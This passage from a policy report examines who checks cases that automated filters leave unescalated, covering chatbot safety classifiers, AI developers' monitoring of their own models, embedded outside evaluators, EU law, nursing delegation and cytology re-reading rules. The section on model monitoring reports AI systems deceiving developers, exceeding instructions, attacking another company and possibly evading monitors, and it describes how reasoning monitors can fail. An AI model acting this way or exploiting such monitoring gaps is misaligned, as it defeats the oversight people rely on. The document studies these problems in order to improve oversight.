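As with Basu and colleagues' two-stage tools, a case counts only if both stages flag it. Suppose users make 1,000 dangerous requests and each stage catches 90% of those it receives. The first classifier passes 900 to the reasoning model, which flags 810. Of the 190 misses, the reasoning model wrongly cleared 90 and never received the other 100.

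If expert auditors recheck only what the reasoning model cleared, they will have a manageable number of conversations about biology to read, but they can find at most 90 of the misses. The other 100 are among the conversations the first classifier judged to be about something else, which on a general-purpose chatbot means almost all conversations.

### Monitoring the models themselves

Developers also monitor their own models. The cases here are things a model has done, such as deceiving its developers or going beyond its instructions, and a second model checks the first one's actions or written reasoning for signs of them. The need for this monitoring became obvious in 2026, when autonomous systems from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more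 incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

There is no licence for reviewing these alerts, as there is for nursing, so each company decides who is qualified. The usual candidates are alignment researchers and engineers. A company's own staff may well be the only people who understand its systems, but they are also colleagues of the people who want to release the model.

How much the monitors miss is uncertain. Anthropic's newer monitors, some of which already run in production, are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

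Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work less well if that reasoning becomes less informative, which can happen. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, mentions a drop in how well the reasoning of the company's "Astra-class" models can be monitored. Korbak had worked on finding the cause. If alerts fall by half after a new model arrives, someone has to read unflagged material to tell whether the model is behaving better or the monitor is missing more.

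### What outside evaluators may see

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, which in principle could let independent experts see unflagged material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in assessing such models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. They must also be independent, for example by holding no equity in the company. These criteria are more demanding than any OpenAI has published for the people who read its users' conversations.

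A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The arrangements differ a good deal in what evaluators may examine.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Does this include unflagged material? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Probably, if that team can see it |
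| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes, explicitly, but only for that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours | Partly, but the first-stage list names only "flagged behaviors" from monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Probably, among the transcripts |
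| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at OpenAI come closest to a proper audit of a filter. They let METR look for failures that OpenAI's "existing tests and monitors may have missed" and choose its own priorities and searches within a training run. However, a monitor that performs well on a training run may do worse in daily use.

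Apollo has the harder task. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. It cannot establish that from flagged behaviour alone, because the monitors may have missed some attempts. Apollo evidently understands this, since in September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave whether a company's monitors cover all deployments as an example of what outsiders need to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

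Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its AI safety pilot, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the programme's narrow scopes in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

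Transluce's terms show how an evaluator can limit the damage from restricted access. Its staff get six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. But according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will at least know if OpenAI turned down a request for unflagged transcripts. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

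Anthropic's terms are more generous. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company cannot veto METR's risk analysis and gave the six METR staff company hardware and office space. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If a future assessment covers the monitors, the public may learn that METR found misses without learning what they were.

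OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments therefore do not help find users who are planning an attack but whom no classifier has flagged.

### Meta's reviews of its own products

At Meta, human risk assessors used to review planned changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch for risks such as harm to privacy or to young people. Citing internal documents, NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. Human review would no longer be the default, but humans would still review projects that raised new risks or whose teams asked for it.

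The product team itself then reviews the cases that the filter does not escalate. It knows the product best, but it also wants to launch it. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. The filter also depends on the team's answers to a questionnaire, so an engineer who does not recognise a risk to teenagers won't mention it and is unlikely to ask for a human review.

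Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This division of labour seems sensible if the system can recognise a novel issue. But it has the fewest past examples to learn from in novel cases, so its "low-risk" label is least trustworthy there. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

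In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Business Insider reported that the company told staff it was moving from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. The remaining experts can concentrate on the cases that reach them, but fewer people are left to check the others.

Meta told its staff that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. NPR's sources did not all agree on why, but EU law sets more requirements for platforms, including on who reviews their decisions.

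### What EU law requires of reviewers

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions through an internal complaints system. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified".

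The right to complain also covers people who reported a post that the platform then left up. This gives non-escalated cases a route to a qualified person, and OpenAI's process for violent conversations has no route as clear. But Article 20 applies only if someone notices the post and reports it.

Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish their moderators' qualifications and language skills, along with the training and support the moderators get. It requires only disclosure, so a platform that hired moderators with no relevant background would comply by reporting that accurately. Disclosure can still be useful, because a platform that has to publish how few of its moderators read Maltese has a reason to hire more who do.

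Article 15 covers a wider group of services and requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that human oversight and safeguards supplement its automated systems. It gives no error rates or qualifications, but refers readers to separate data files for the detailed disclosures.

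An error rate is also hard to interpret unless the company explains how it was measured. Article 15 does not explicitly require the figure to include harmful material the tools missed. A platform could calculate it from removals it later reversed, which would count false alarms but not misses.

These articles do not require anyone to read a sample of unflagged posts, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation on services to monitor what users store or send. There are good reasons for this, since such an obligation could lead to state-mandated surveillance of everyone's messages. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from their moderation systems, and pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could reasonably ask to see unflagged material, but the Act does not require auditors to do so.

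The EU's AI Act is more specific about the people who oversee a system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that those people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Authority matters most for a receiving reviewer, who needs permission to re-escalate a case as well as the skill to recognise when a case needs it.

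These duties depend on whether the Act classes a system as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but not content moderation or the monitoring of chatbot users. Article 26 therefore covers a hospital's triage filter, but generally not a classifier that searches chatbot conversations for signs of planned shootings.

The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as emergency triage, so a hospital needs to confirm which date applies to it. Even after the duties apply, the Act does not explicitly require the overseer to look at the patients the system ranked as least urgent, and even an overseer with full authority to reverse decisions cannot reverse one they have not seen.

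## What do clinical rules require before work passes to less-qualified staff?

A physician in New York who knowingly lets an unlicensed assistant triage patients commits professional misconduct, even if the assistant is good at it. The New York State Education Department's *Utilization of Medical Assistants* (2010, revised 2023) lists triage first among the tasks that unlicensed staff cannot perform. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but largely leaves organisations to decide who counts as competent. American health regulators are much more specific, but they assume that a licensed person decides to delegate the work. When a filter sends a message to a medical assistant, perhaps nobody has made that decision.

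### Licences and the ways of passing work on

Each US state's law sets what doctors and nurses may do, and a licensing board can discipline those who go beyond it. Nurses hold several grades of licence. Advanced practice registered nurses, who include nurse practitioners, can diagnose and prescribe. Registered nurses assess patients and plan their care. Licensed practical nurses train for a shorter time and work under direction. Medical assistants often have no licence at all. Some have a certificate from a national organisation, but in New York this doesn't allow them to do extra tasks.

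The American Nurses Association (ANA), which represents the profession, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together its regulators, jointly published the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019). The guidelines apply where a state's nursing law does not address an issue, and they distinguish delegation from assignment. An assignment is routine work covered by someone's job and basic training, such as a nursing assistant taking a temperature. Delegation lets someone perform a specific task beyond that role after extra training and a competence check. The guidelines do not cover handoffs, such as when one registered nurse passes a patient to another at the end of a shift.

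Delegation also brings a duty to supervise. The American Nurses Association's *ANA's Principles for Delegation by Registered Nurses to Unlicensed Assistive Personnel (UAP)* (2013) defines supervision as actively directing, guiding and influencing the outcome of someone's work. By that definition, the named manager of a team that answers messages would also have to take an active part in directing and guiding the team's work.

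ANA and NCSBN acknowledge a long-running debate over where assignment ends and delegation begins. Answering sorted messages could count as either. Even if it is an assignment, a licensed nurse must still make sure that the assistant does it completely and correctly. A clinic cannot remove that duty by writing "answers routine messages" into a job description.

### Who has to do what

Before any nurse delegates work, the employer must name a nurse leader to oversee delegation. This leader decides which tasks staff may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. Written policies must also cover what staff may not delegate. The employer must train the people who will receive the work, test them on each task, keep the results on file and retest them periodically.

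The nurse then decides whether to delegate a particular task for a particular patient. When delegating, the nurse explains the task, stays available for questions, and follows up with both the assistant and the patient. If delegation seems inappropriate, the nurse should do the work.

Assistants also have a duty to refuse work they aren't trained for or don't feel comfortable doing. They should speak up if they don't perform a task often enough to do it safely. They must report concerns about the patient to the nurse, and they cannot pass a delegated task to anyone else.

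The guidelines keep the nurse accountable for the patient and make the assistant responsible for the task. Under ANA's principles, the nurse remains accountable for the outcome provided that the assistant did the task as instructed. A nurse may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decision-making, even to a trusted assistant.

### The five rights and one message

The guidelines condense all this into five "rights", conditions the nurse checks before delegating. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic: "Can I have a note for work for Thursday and Friday? My calf has been sore since the flight home and I can't stand at the till all day." The filter scores the message 0.08 and sends it to a medical assistant. A sore calf after a long flight is often a strained muscle, but it can be a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs.

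| Right | What ANA and NCSBN require | Can the filter satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The activity is in the assistant's job description or the employer's written policies | Yes for the work note, no for the sore calf |
| Circumstance | The patient's condition is stable | No, because nobody has assessed the patient |
| Person | The assistant has the skills and knowledge for the activity | Partly, using the results of tests that people have to run |
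| Directions and communication | The assistant gets instructions specific to the patient, understands them and agrees to the task | Partly, but a person has to answer questions |
| Supervision and evaluation | A licensed nurse monitors the work, follows up and evaluates the outcome | No, although software can send reminders |

The filter can check the patient's request against a list of approved tasks, which could well include preparing a work note from a template. But someone must also decide whether the calf matters, which the patient did not ask for and which is an assessment. The assistant can't avoid that assessment by handling only the note, because ignoring the calf amounts to deciding that it is harmless.

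The filter fails most clearly on the right circumstance. Under ANA's principles, the nurse first assesses the patient and determines whether their condition is stable and predictable, but nobody has done that here. Using the score of 0.08 as proof that the patient is stable assumes that the filter is right, which somebody still needs to check. Under the guidelines, the assistant should also tell the nurse if the patient's condition changes, but an assistant who has only one message has no earlier condition to compare it with.

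Software can help find the right person by keeping records, so the filter could send messages only to assistants who have passed a recent test. Deciding what to test is harder, because an assistant who writes excellent work notes may never have heard of a clot in the leg. Practice will not help much either, because serious cases are rare. In the invented clinic, one in every 393 non-escalated messages is serious, so an assistant who answers 50 a day would see one about every eight working days, and few of those would involve calf symptoms.

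Standard instructions could help more. The clinic could attach a rule to every message that the assistant must refer any new pain, swelling or breathlessness to a nurse. This would probably have caught the message about the calf, but it would also send nurses many messages about sore backs. Even with this rule, the guidelines call for a two-way conversation in which the assistant can ask questions or decline the task, so the queue needs a way for the assistant to decline a message and a nurse who responds when that happens.

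Supervision is the right that takes the most time to satisfy. If a nurse had to follow up on each of the clinic's 7,860 non-escalated messages, the clinic would lose most of the time the filter saves. It will therefore be tempted to supervise only when assistants report problems. That works when an assistant is unsure about a message, but an assistant who is confidently wrong won't report a problem.

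### Who delegated the message?

The five rights were written for a nurse who knows the patient and the task. A filter sorts messages from people nobody has assessed, and nobody knows what the assistant will have to do until someone reads the message. The comparison is still useful because it identifies the work the filter leaves undone. It does not hold for accountability, because a board can question a nurse about her decision and revoke her licence but cannot do either to a classifier.

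Suppose the patient does have a clot and it reaches her lungs. The assistant sent the work note, as the queue required. Under ANA's principles, the nurse who delegated the task would be accountable for the outcome, but no nurse delegated it.

A licensing board would probably look first at the physician who supervises the assistant. The Medical Board of California's *Medical Assistants* makes the physician responsible for the appropriate use of unlicensed staff. The Oregon Medical Board's *Use of Unlicensed Healthcare Personnel* makes the physician or physician associate responsible for ensuring that an assistant is qualified and competent. Yet this physician never saw the message and may not know the filter's threshold. Nurses can be in the same position. In *Regulating at the AI frontier*, Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that nurses may have to answer for outcomes influenced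 by AI that they did not design, do not fully understand or have no authority to override.

The employer fits the role of delegator better, since it bought the filter, chose the threshold and decided that low scores go to assistants. But ANA and NCSBN allow only a licensed nurse to delegate, partly because the nurse is at the point of care and can judge the patient's needs. An employer can be legally liable without being a delegator under that rule. The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), practice advice from a Canadian regulator, treats organisations that use AI chatbots as legally responsible for the information the chatbots provide.

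The vendor may know the filter's error rates best, but it has no licence and no relationship with the patient, and it may disclaim responsibility in its contract, as Doctronic did in its original terms. The Alberta regulator advises nurses who cannot verify an AI tool's output themselves to ask the employer or the vendor for guarantees. A guarantee that the filter is accurate on average would be useful, but it would not replace an assessment of the woman with the sore calf.

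Utah largely avoided the question in its prescription pilot by promising not to act against physicians merely for being the named prescriber. Standing orders would be a more promising model. These are written instructions that let staff act in defined situations without asking a clinician each time. According to the Washington State Board of Nursing's *Can the licensed practical nurse perform triage or a Medical Screening Exam*, a practical nurse working under a standing order can't modify it alone, and must consult a registered nurse or authorised practitioner when a patient's situation falls outside it. A clinic could treat its threshold and routing rules the same way and have a named physician sign them, so that someone is accountable for the 20 messages the filter misses.

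Such orders are an imperfect model for an automated filter. A nurse can read an order about sore throats and see that it doesn't cover a patient with a stiff neck, but an assistant can't tell from a classifier's score which cases fall outside its scope. The physician would therefore be approving an error rate, and should at least insist on knowing what it is.

### Telephone triage by unlicensed staff

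Nursing boards have dealt for decades with telephone triage, which resembles message sorting because someone has to decide how urgent each patient's call is. The New Hampshire Board of Nursing's *Position Statement and Clinical Practice Advisories* (2018) treats telephone triage as nursing practice. Triage can include assessing symptoms, intervening in a crisis and referring the caller to the right level of care.

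State rules differ on who may do telephone triage. *Telephone Triage in Healthcare Practices*, advice from the malpractice insurer MedPro, notes that some states require registered nurses while others accept trained practical nurses, and that some give medical assistants wider duties. New York bars unlicensed people from doing triage. California's medical board forbids medical assistants from "independently performing telephone triage" and from any task that requires assessment. Washington lets practical nurses triage under direction, and New Hampshire lets them do so with appropriate delegation, in a structured setting with predictable outcomes.

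In the invented clinic, 99.7% of the messages in the routine queue are harmless, which makes the queue predictable but doesn't make each patient predictable. A vendor who used that figure to argue that a filter creates the kind of setting described above would be overlooking this difference. The messages also go to a medical assistant, who would notice less than a practical nurse.

The rules probably change little when work moves from the telephone to written messages. The Washington Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission's *Nursing Telehealth Practice* (2021), an advisory opinion without the force of law, concludes that telehealth does not expand anyone's scope of practice or change the delegation process. Nursing assistants may help a patient take part in a remote visit but may not act as the clinical provider.

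California's word "independently" leaves some room for assistants to work under direction. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, medical assistants answer sorted messages on a team that includes physicians and pharmacists, so they can reasonably be described as working that way. It would be much harder to defend having an assistant handle a queue alone with no clinician to ask.

These rules also have a gap, because they restrict what unlicensed people may do but do not cover software filters. If the filter decides that a message is routine and the assistant only answers it, the clinic can say that no unlicensed person performed triage, even though the software triaged the message with no licensed person involved.

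### What nursing bodies have said about AI

Few laws address this gap. Galatzan and colleagues reviewed legislation in the 50 states and the District of Columbia through March 2025. Twelve states had enacted AI laws relevant to health care. Five states had proposals to protect nurses' scope of practice or autonomy from AI, but none had passed. Minnesota's proposal would stop hospitals from using technology that limits a registered nurse's "full exercise of independent professional judgment". Oregon and California have since enacted theirs, but those laws mainly stop software from presenting itself as a nurse or another licensed professional and don't specify who should receive the cases it sorts.

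The most relevant proposal is an Illinois bill, *HB4804*, which would forbid AI from making delegation decisions, and from making triage decisions unless a nurse reviews and approves them. Nurses could refuse to use AI or to delegate when patient safety required it. Employers could not retaliate, and they would have to train nurses in the AI system's known failures.

If the invented clinic were in Illinois, a nurse would presumably have to approve every message the filter marked as routine. At 30 seconds each, 7,860 messages would take about 65 hours. That is a lot of time to spend finding some of the 20 misses, and a nurse working that fast may not find many. The bill exempts administrative uses that do not affect clinical decisions, so a clinic might call its filter an administrative tool. That label would be hard to justify after the calf message, in which the filter treated a possible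 clot as paperwork.

The last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *HB4804* (2026), is a referral to the House Rules Committee on 6 February. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Registered Nurse Use of AI*, still listed it as in committee in June.

Professional bodies have mostly issued principles. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* supports AI that aids nurses' clinical judgement without replacing it. The Alberta regulator says AI may assist "but does not decide"; for example, it says a nurse should verify the results of a screening questionnaire run by AI. The American Nurses Association (2026) published a report on a meeting of nursing leaders, who listed unclear accountability and liability among the main risks. According to Pennic (2026), in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*,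 the report makes nurses the final accountable decision-makers.

That principle makes sense when a nurse sees an AI recommendation and can reject it, but it is much less helpful when no nurse sees the message. A nurse who never saw the message about the sore calf can hardly be the final decision-maker, and a board that held her accountable would be blaming her for the clinic's routing rules.

Regulators know that the law is unsettled. In *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era* (2025), a review written mainly by NCSBN staff, Zhong, Spector and colleagues give incorrect triage as an example of an error where it is unclear how responsibility is divided between the nurse and the AI system. They propose clear liability frameworks and want state boards to add accountability for AI use to their licensing policies. Galatzan and colleagues write that many states' nursing laws do not account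 for decisions shared with "nonhuman agents", which could make it hard for boards to investigate harm caused by AI.

### Physicians who must review a share of the charts

Some states' laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants come closer to requiring a check on non-escalated cases. These clinicians see patients on their own and decide which ones need a physician. In these states, a physician must then read a set share of their records, which will include those of patients who were never referred.

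The share of nurse practitioners' charts that a physician must review varies by state. In 2025, Missouri required nurse practitioners to submit at least 10% of their charts to a collaborating physician every 14 days, and 20% of those in which they prescribed controlled substances. Tennessee required physicians to review 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days, along with the records of every patient prescribed a controlled drug. Mississippi required review of 10% of charts or 20 charts a month, whichever was smaller. Laboratories that read cervical smears must also re-examine some of the slides they have marked normal.

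Under these rules, the reviewer is more qualified than the person who made the first decision, and the riskiest cases get extra attention. A filter's designer could copy both features. The percentages are less impressive, since a 10% random sample of the clinic's non-escalated messages would contain about two of the 20 misses, and a sample capped at 20 messages would contain a miss only about one time in 20. If nurse practitioners choose which charts to submit, they can also leave out the visits that went badly.

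It is unclear whether chart review makes patients safer. Researchers have mostly studied restrictions on nurse practitioners as a package, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reading 10% of charts instead of 5% or none. In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, but found no evidence of an effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Few of the mistakes a physician might find in a chart would show up in either of those measures.

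Some states have dropped or limited these requirements. California ended its 5% minimum for certain physician assistants' charts in 2020. Illinois lets advanced practice nurses apply to work without a written agreement with a physician after 4,000 hours of clinical experience and 250 hours of further training. Experience is a reasonable basis for trusting nurses because they learn from patients who come back worse, but a filter that nobody audits can process messages for years without such feedback.

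### California's limit on automated denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make those decisions, and they must consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment. The law is stricter than Galatzan and colleagues suggest when they describe it, together with a Maryland law, as prohibiting insurers from making AI the sole basis for such decisions.

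The law stops software from denying a request on its own, but not from approving one. This is sensible because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

Applied to patient messages, the same principle would let a filter escalate a message on its own but require a licensed person to confirm that a message is routine. Insurers approve most requests, so only a manageable minority of their decisions are reserved for licensed staff. In the clinic, most decisions would be reserved, because the ones that can hurt patients are the 7,860 non-escalations. Reviewing those messages is most of the work the filter was supposed to save. A clinic could still reserve a narrower set of actions for licensed staff, such as telling a patient with a symptom that they don't need to be seen.

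Requiring a licensed person to make a decision does not guarantee that they will think about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. These doctors were all licensed, so SB 1120's requirement to consider the individual patient matters as much as its requirement for a qualified reviewer.

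### Are credentials a good guide to competence?

The obvious objection to all these rules is that they can exclude people who are able to do the work. In its guidance, New York accepts that an unlicensed person may be "capable" of a task but still forbids them to do it. A medical assistant who has answered messages for 15 years may be better at spotting a dangerous one than a newly qualified nurse, but only the nurse may triage.

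Critics of licensing also suspect that the rules protect incomes. The professions help to write the rules and benefit when others cannot do the same work. Kleiner and colleagues found higher prices without any measurable gain in safety, which is what these critics would expect. Differences between states strengthen the suspicion, because an assistant is equally competent in either state. In 2025, a new Nevada law allowed registered nurses to delegate to medical assistants, although the assistants had not suddenly become more competent. The Nevada State Board of Nursing (2026) attributes the change to "a need within the healthcare community".

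Some of the best evidence for and against relying on credentials comes from a 2022 working paper by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen. They compared nurse practitioners with physicians in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using quasi-random differences in who treated each patient. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients had worse outcomes, so credentials were informative. But performance varied more within each profession than between the two. In 38% of randomly chosen pairs, the nurse practitioner outperformed the physician, so an employer that looked only at credentials would have chosen the weaker clinician.

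Neither group in that study sorted messages, and both had far more training than a medical assistant. The gap between an assistant and a physician may well be wider, but the study can't show that.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a licence was never supposed to be sufficient. New York presumes that licensed people have the judgement to practise safely, but it also treats it as misconduct for them to accept work they know, or have reason to know, they are not competent to do. ANA and NCSBN require employers to test staff of every grade, including registered nurses, on each delegated task. SB 1120 requires both a licence and competence in the specific clinical issue, so a dermatologist reviewing a message about chest pain would meet only the first requirement.

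Unlike a competence test, a licence also gives a board the power to investigate a reviewer and stop them from practising. This is a good reason to make a licensed person answerable for the pipeline, but a weaker reason to require a licence for everyone who reads routine messages. Those readers need to stop when they see a warning sign like the sore calf, and a clinic can test whether they would by giving them messages to which it already knows the answer.

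## How do screening programmes treat the cases marked normal?

Most of the people a screening programme examines do not need treatment, and there are too few specialists to look at every slide or photograph. A technician or trained grader therefore decides which results are normal, and most of those results go out without a second opinion. American laboratories that read cervical smears must test their staff every year, and federal rules also cover what happens to the slides their staff call normal.

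The technician's job is much like a filter's, so the rules for checking technicians are a good starting point for checking a filter. Several programmes have also given part of the job to software, and researchers have measured the results.

### The American rules for cervical smears

A trained technician called a cytotechnologist examines a cervical smear, a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked technologists, some paid by the slide, were missing cancers. Congress tightened the law the following year, and the current laboratory standards are in *Analytic Systems*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

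A technologist can close only the cases they call negative. If a slide shows any abnormality on a fixed list, a technical supervisor, who is a pathologist, must confirm the reading and sign the report. The list runs from slightly odd cells of "undetermined significance" to cancer. It also includes reactive and reparative changes, which are usually harmless signs of inflammation or healing. The technologist therefore has to notice that something is abnormal but, unlike the medical assistant who got the message about the sore calf, does not have to decide whether it matters.

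This freedom to close cases applies only to cervical and other gynaecological slides. The technical supervisor must review every slide of samples from elsewhere in the body, such as urine or fluid from the lungs.

Laboratories must report an unreadable slide as unsatisfactory. CMS (2025), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, tells its inspectors that such a slide should not count as negative or normal. A classifier that produces only a score has no equivalent category, so a message it can't interpret may get a low score and end up in the routine queue.

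### Re-reading a tenth of the negatives

Someone must re-read the slides from at least 10% of the cases that technologists call negative. If a technologist calls 90 cases negative, at least nine get a second reading and up to 81 get only one.

The second reader can be the technical supervisor, a cytology general supervisor or an experienced technologist. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology general supervisor qualifications* defines "experienced" as having at least three years of full-time work as a technologist in the past ten. A technologist with three years' experience can therefore re-read slides passed by a colleague with twenty. The rule excludes beginners, but it is laxer than requiring the second reader to be more qualified than the first.

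The laboratory chooses the cases at random, but the selection must include some patients who are more likely than average to develop cervical cancer. CMS expects laboratories to have written criteria for identifying these patients and a procedure that keeps the first readers from knowing which slides will be checked again. Otherwise they could take extra care over those slides and hurry through the others. The regulation does not require the laboratory to hide the first result from the second reader, who may expect to find nothing in a slide that a colleague has already passed.

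The second reading must be finished before the laboratory reports the result, so the patients in the sample benefit from it directly, whereas most patients sampled in the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot would not. The second reading also delays some patients' results. A delay would matter more for a clinic's messages than for smears, so a clinic that held back a tenth of its routine replies until a nurse had read the messages would need the nurse to read them quickly.

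As with chart review, a random tenth of the negatives would contain only about a tenth of the misses, although the extra attention to higher-risk patients probably raises that share somewhat. Most of the value of re-reading must therefore come from what the laboratory learns about its readers. Whether a 10% sample is large enough for that depends on how rare the misses are.

CMS says that laboratories staffed only by pathologists who qualify as technical supervisors are exempt, as are pathologists who work alone. They must still have a programme for finding errors that includes a retrospective review of negative cases, comparisons between smears and biopsies, and yearly statistics.

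This exemption is in the guidance for inspectors, not in the regulation. The regulation applies the 10% rule to cases read by people who qualify as general supervisors or technologists, and a technical supervisor automatically qualifies as a general supervisor. Without the guidance, a strict inspector could read the rule as covering pathologists' negatives too. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to have someone better qualified check the work, since a pathologist-only laboratory has nobody better qualified. But pathologists also get tired and overlook things, and a colleague could catch some of those mistakes.

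### Limits on speed, and tests for readers

Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and reading 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes per slide. Someone who reads slides for four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to the person, so a technologist who has read 100 slides at one laboratory can't read more at another in the same period. The regulation also forbids laboratories from using the figure as a performance target.

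The technical supervisor also sets a personal slide limit for each technologist, based on what re-reading their negative slides has found and how often the supervisor agrees with their other readings. The supervisor must reconsider this limit at least every six months. A technologist who misses abnormalities may therefore get fewer slides. None of the delegation rules for nurses and medical assistants limits how many messages a person may answer in a day, so a clinic with a backlog can ask its assistants to work faster.

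*Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the yearly test. Everyone who reads cervical smears, including pathologists, gets ten slides and up to two hours, and must score at least 90%.

| Result | What must happen next |
|---|---|
| Fails the first test | Takes another 10-slide test within 45 days of the laboratory learning of the failure |
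| Fails the second test | Gets remedial training, and someone re-examines every smear they read until they pass a 20-slide test |
| Fails the 20-slide test | Stops reading smears at once, and needs at least 35 hours of further education and a pass on another 20-slide test to resume |

The scoring rules penalise misses most heavily. A reader who calls a high-grade lesion or a cancer normal loses points rather than just earning none, so one such mistake is enough to fail the 10-slide test. A technologist who mistakes a low-grade lesion for a high-grade one still gets full marks, since either answer would send the slide to a pathologist, but a pathologist who makes the same mistake gets only half marks because the patient receives the pathologist's answer.

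A clinic could use this idea to test its assistants. To pass, an assistant who reads the message about the calf has to send it to someone who would think of a blood clot, but does not have to think of one themselves.

Ten slides, however, are too few to reliably separate a good reader from a mediocre one, although the test can identify someone who is very bad at the job. Suppose each slide counts simply as right or wrong. A reader who gets one in five wrong still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and a better reader who gets only one in ten wrong would fail about a quarter of the time.

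### Looking back when disease appears

When a patient's current smear shows a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also review all her normal smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her physician and issue an amended report. It must also compare smears that suggested serious disease with any biopsy results it holds, and work out the reasons for any differences.

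This finds misses more efficiently than a random sample, because the past smears of a woman who now has a high-grade lesion are much more likely to include a mistake. The clinic could do the same for messages. If the patient with the sore calf were admitted to hospital with a clot, someone could re-read everything she had sent in the previous month and check how the filter had scored it. The clinic would have to keep the scores and find out about the admission.

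A look-back can't produce a miss rate, because it covers only patients whose disease was found and who had used the same laboratory before. Hindsight can also bias the review, since a reviewer who knows that a woman has cancer may see warning signs in an old slide that few people would have noticed at the time.

The yearly statistics provide something like a miss rate, because each laboratory must count the negative cases that a second reading reclassified as abnormal. It must also compare each reader's results with those of the whole laboratory. The regulation does not require laboratories to publish these numbers.

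### Diabetic eye screening in England

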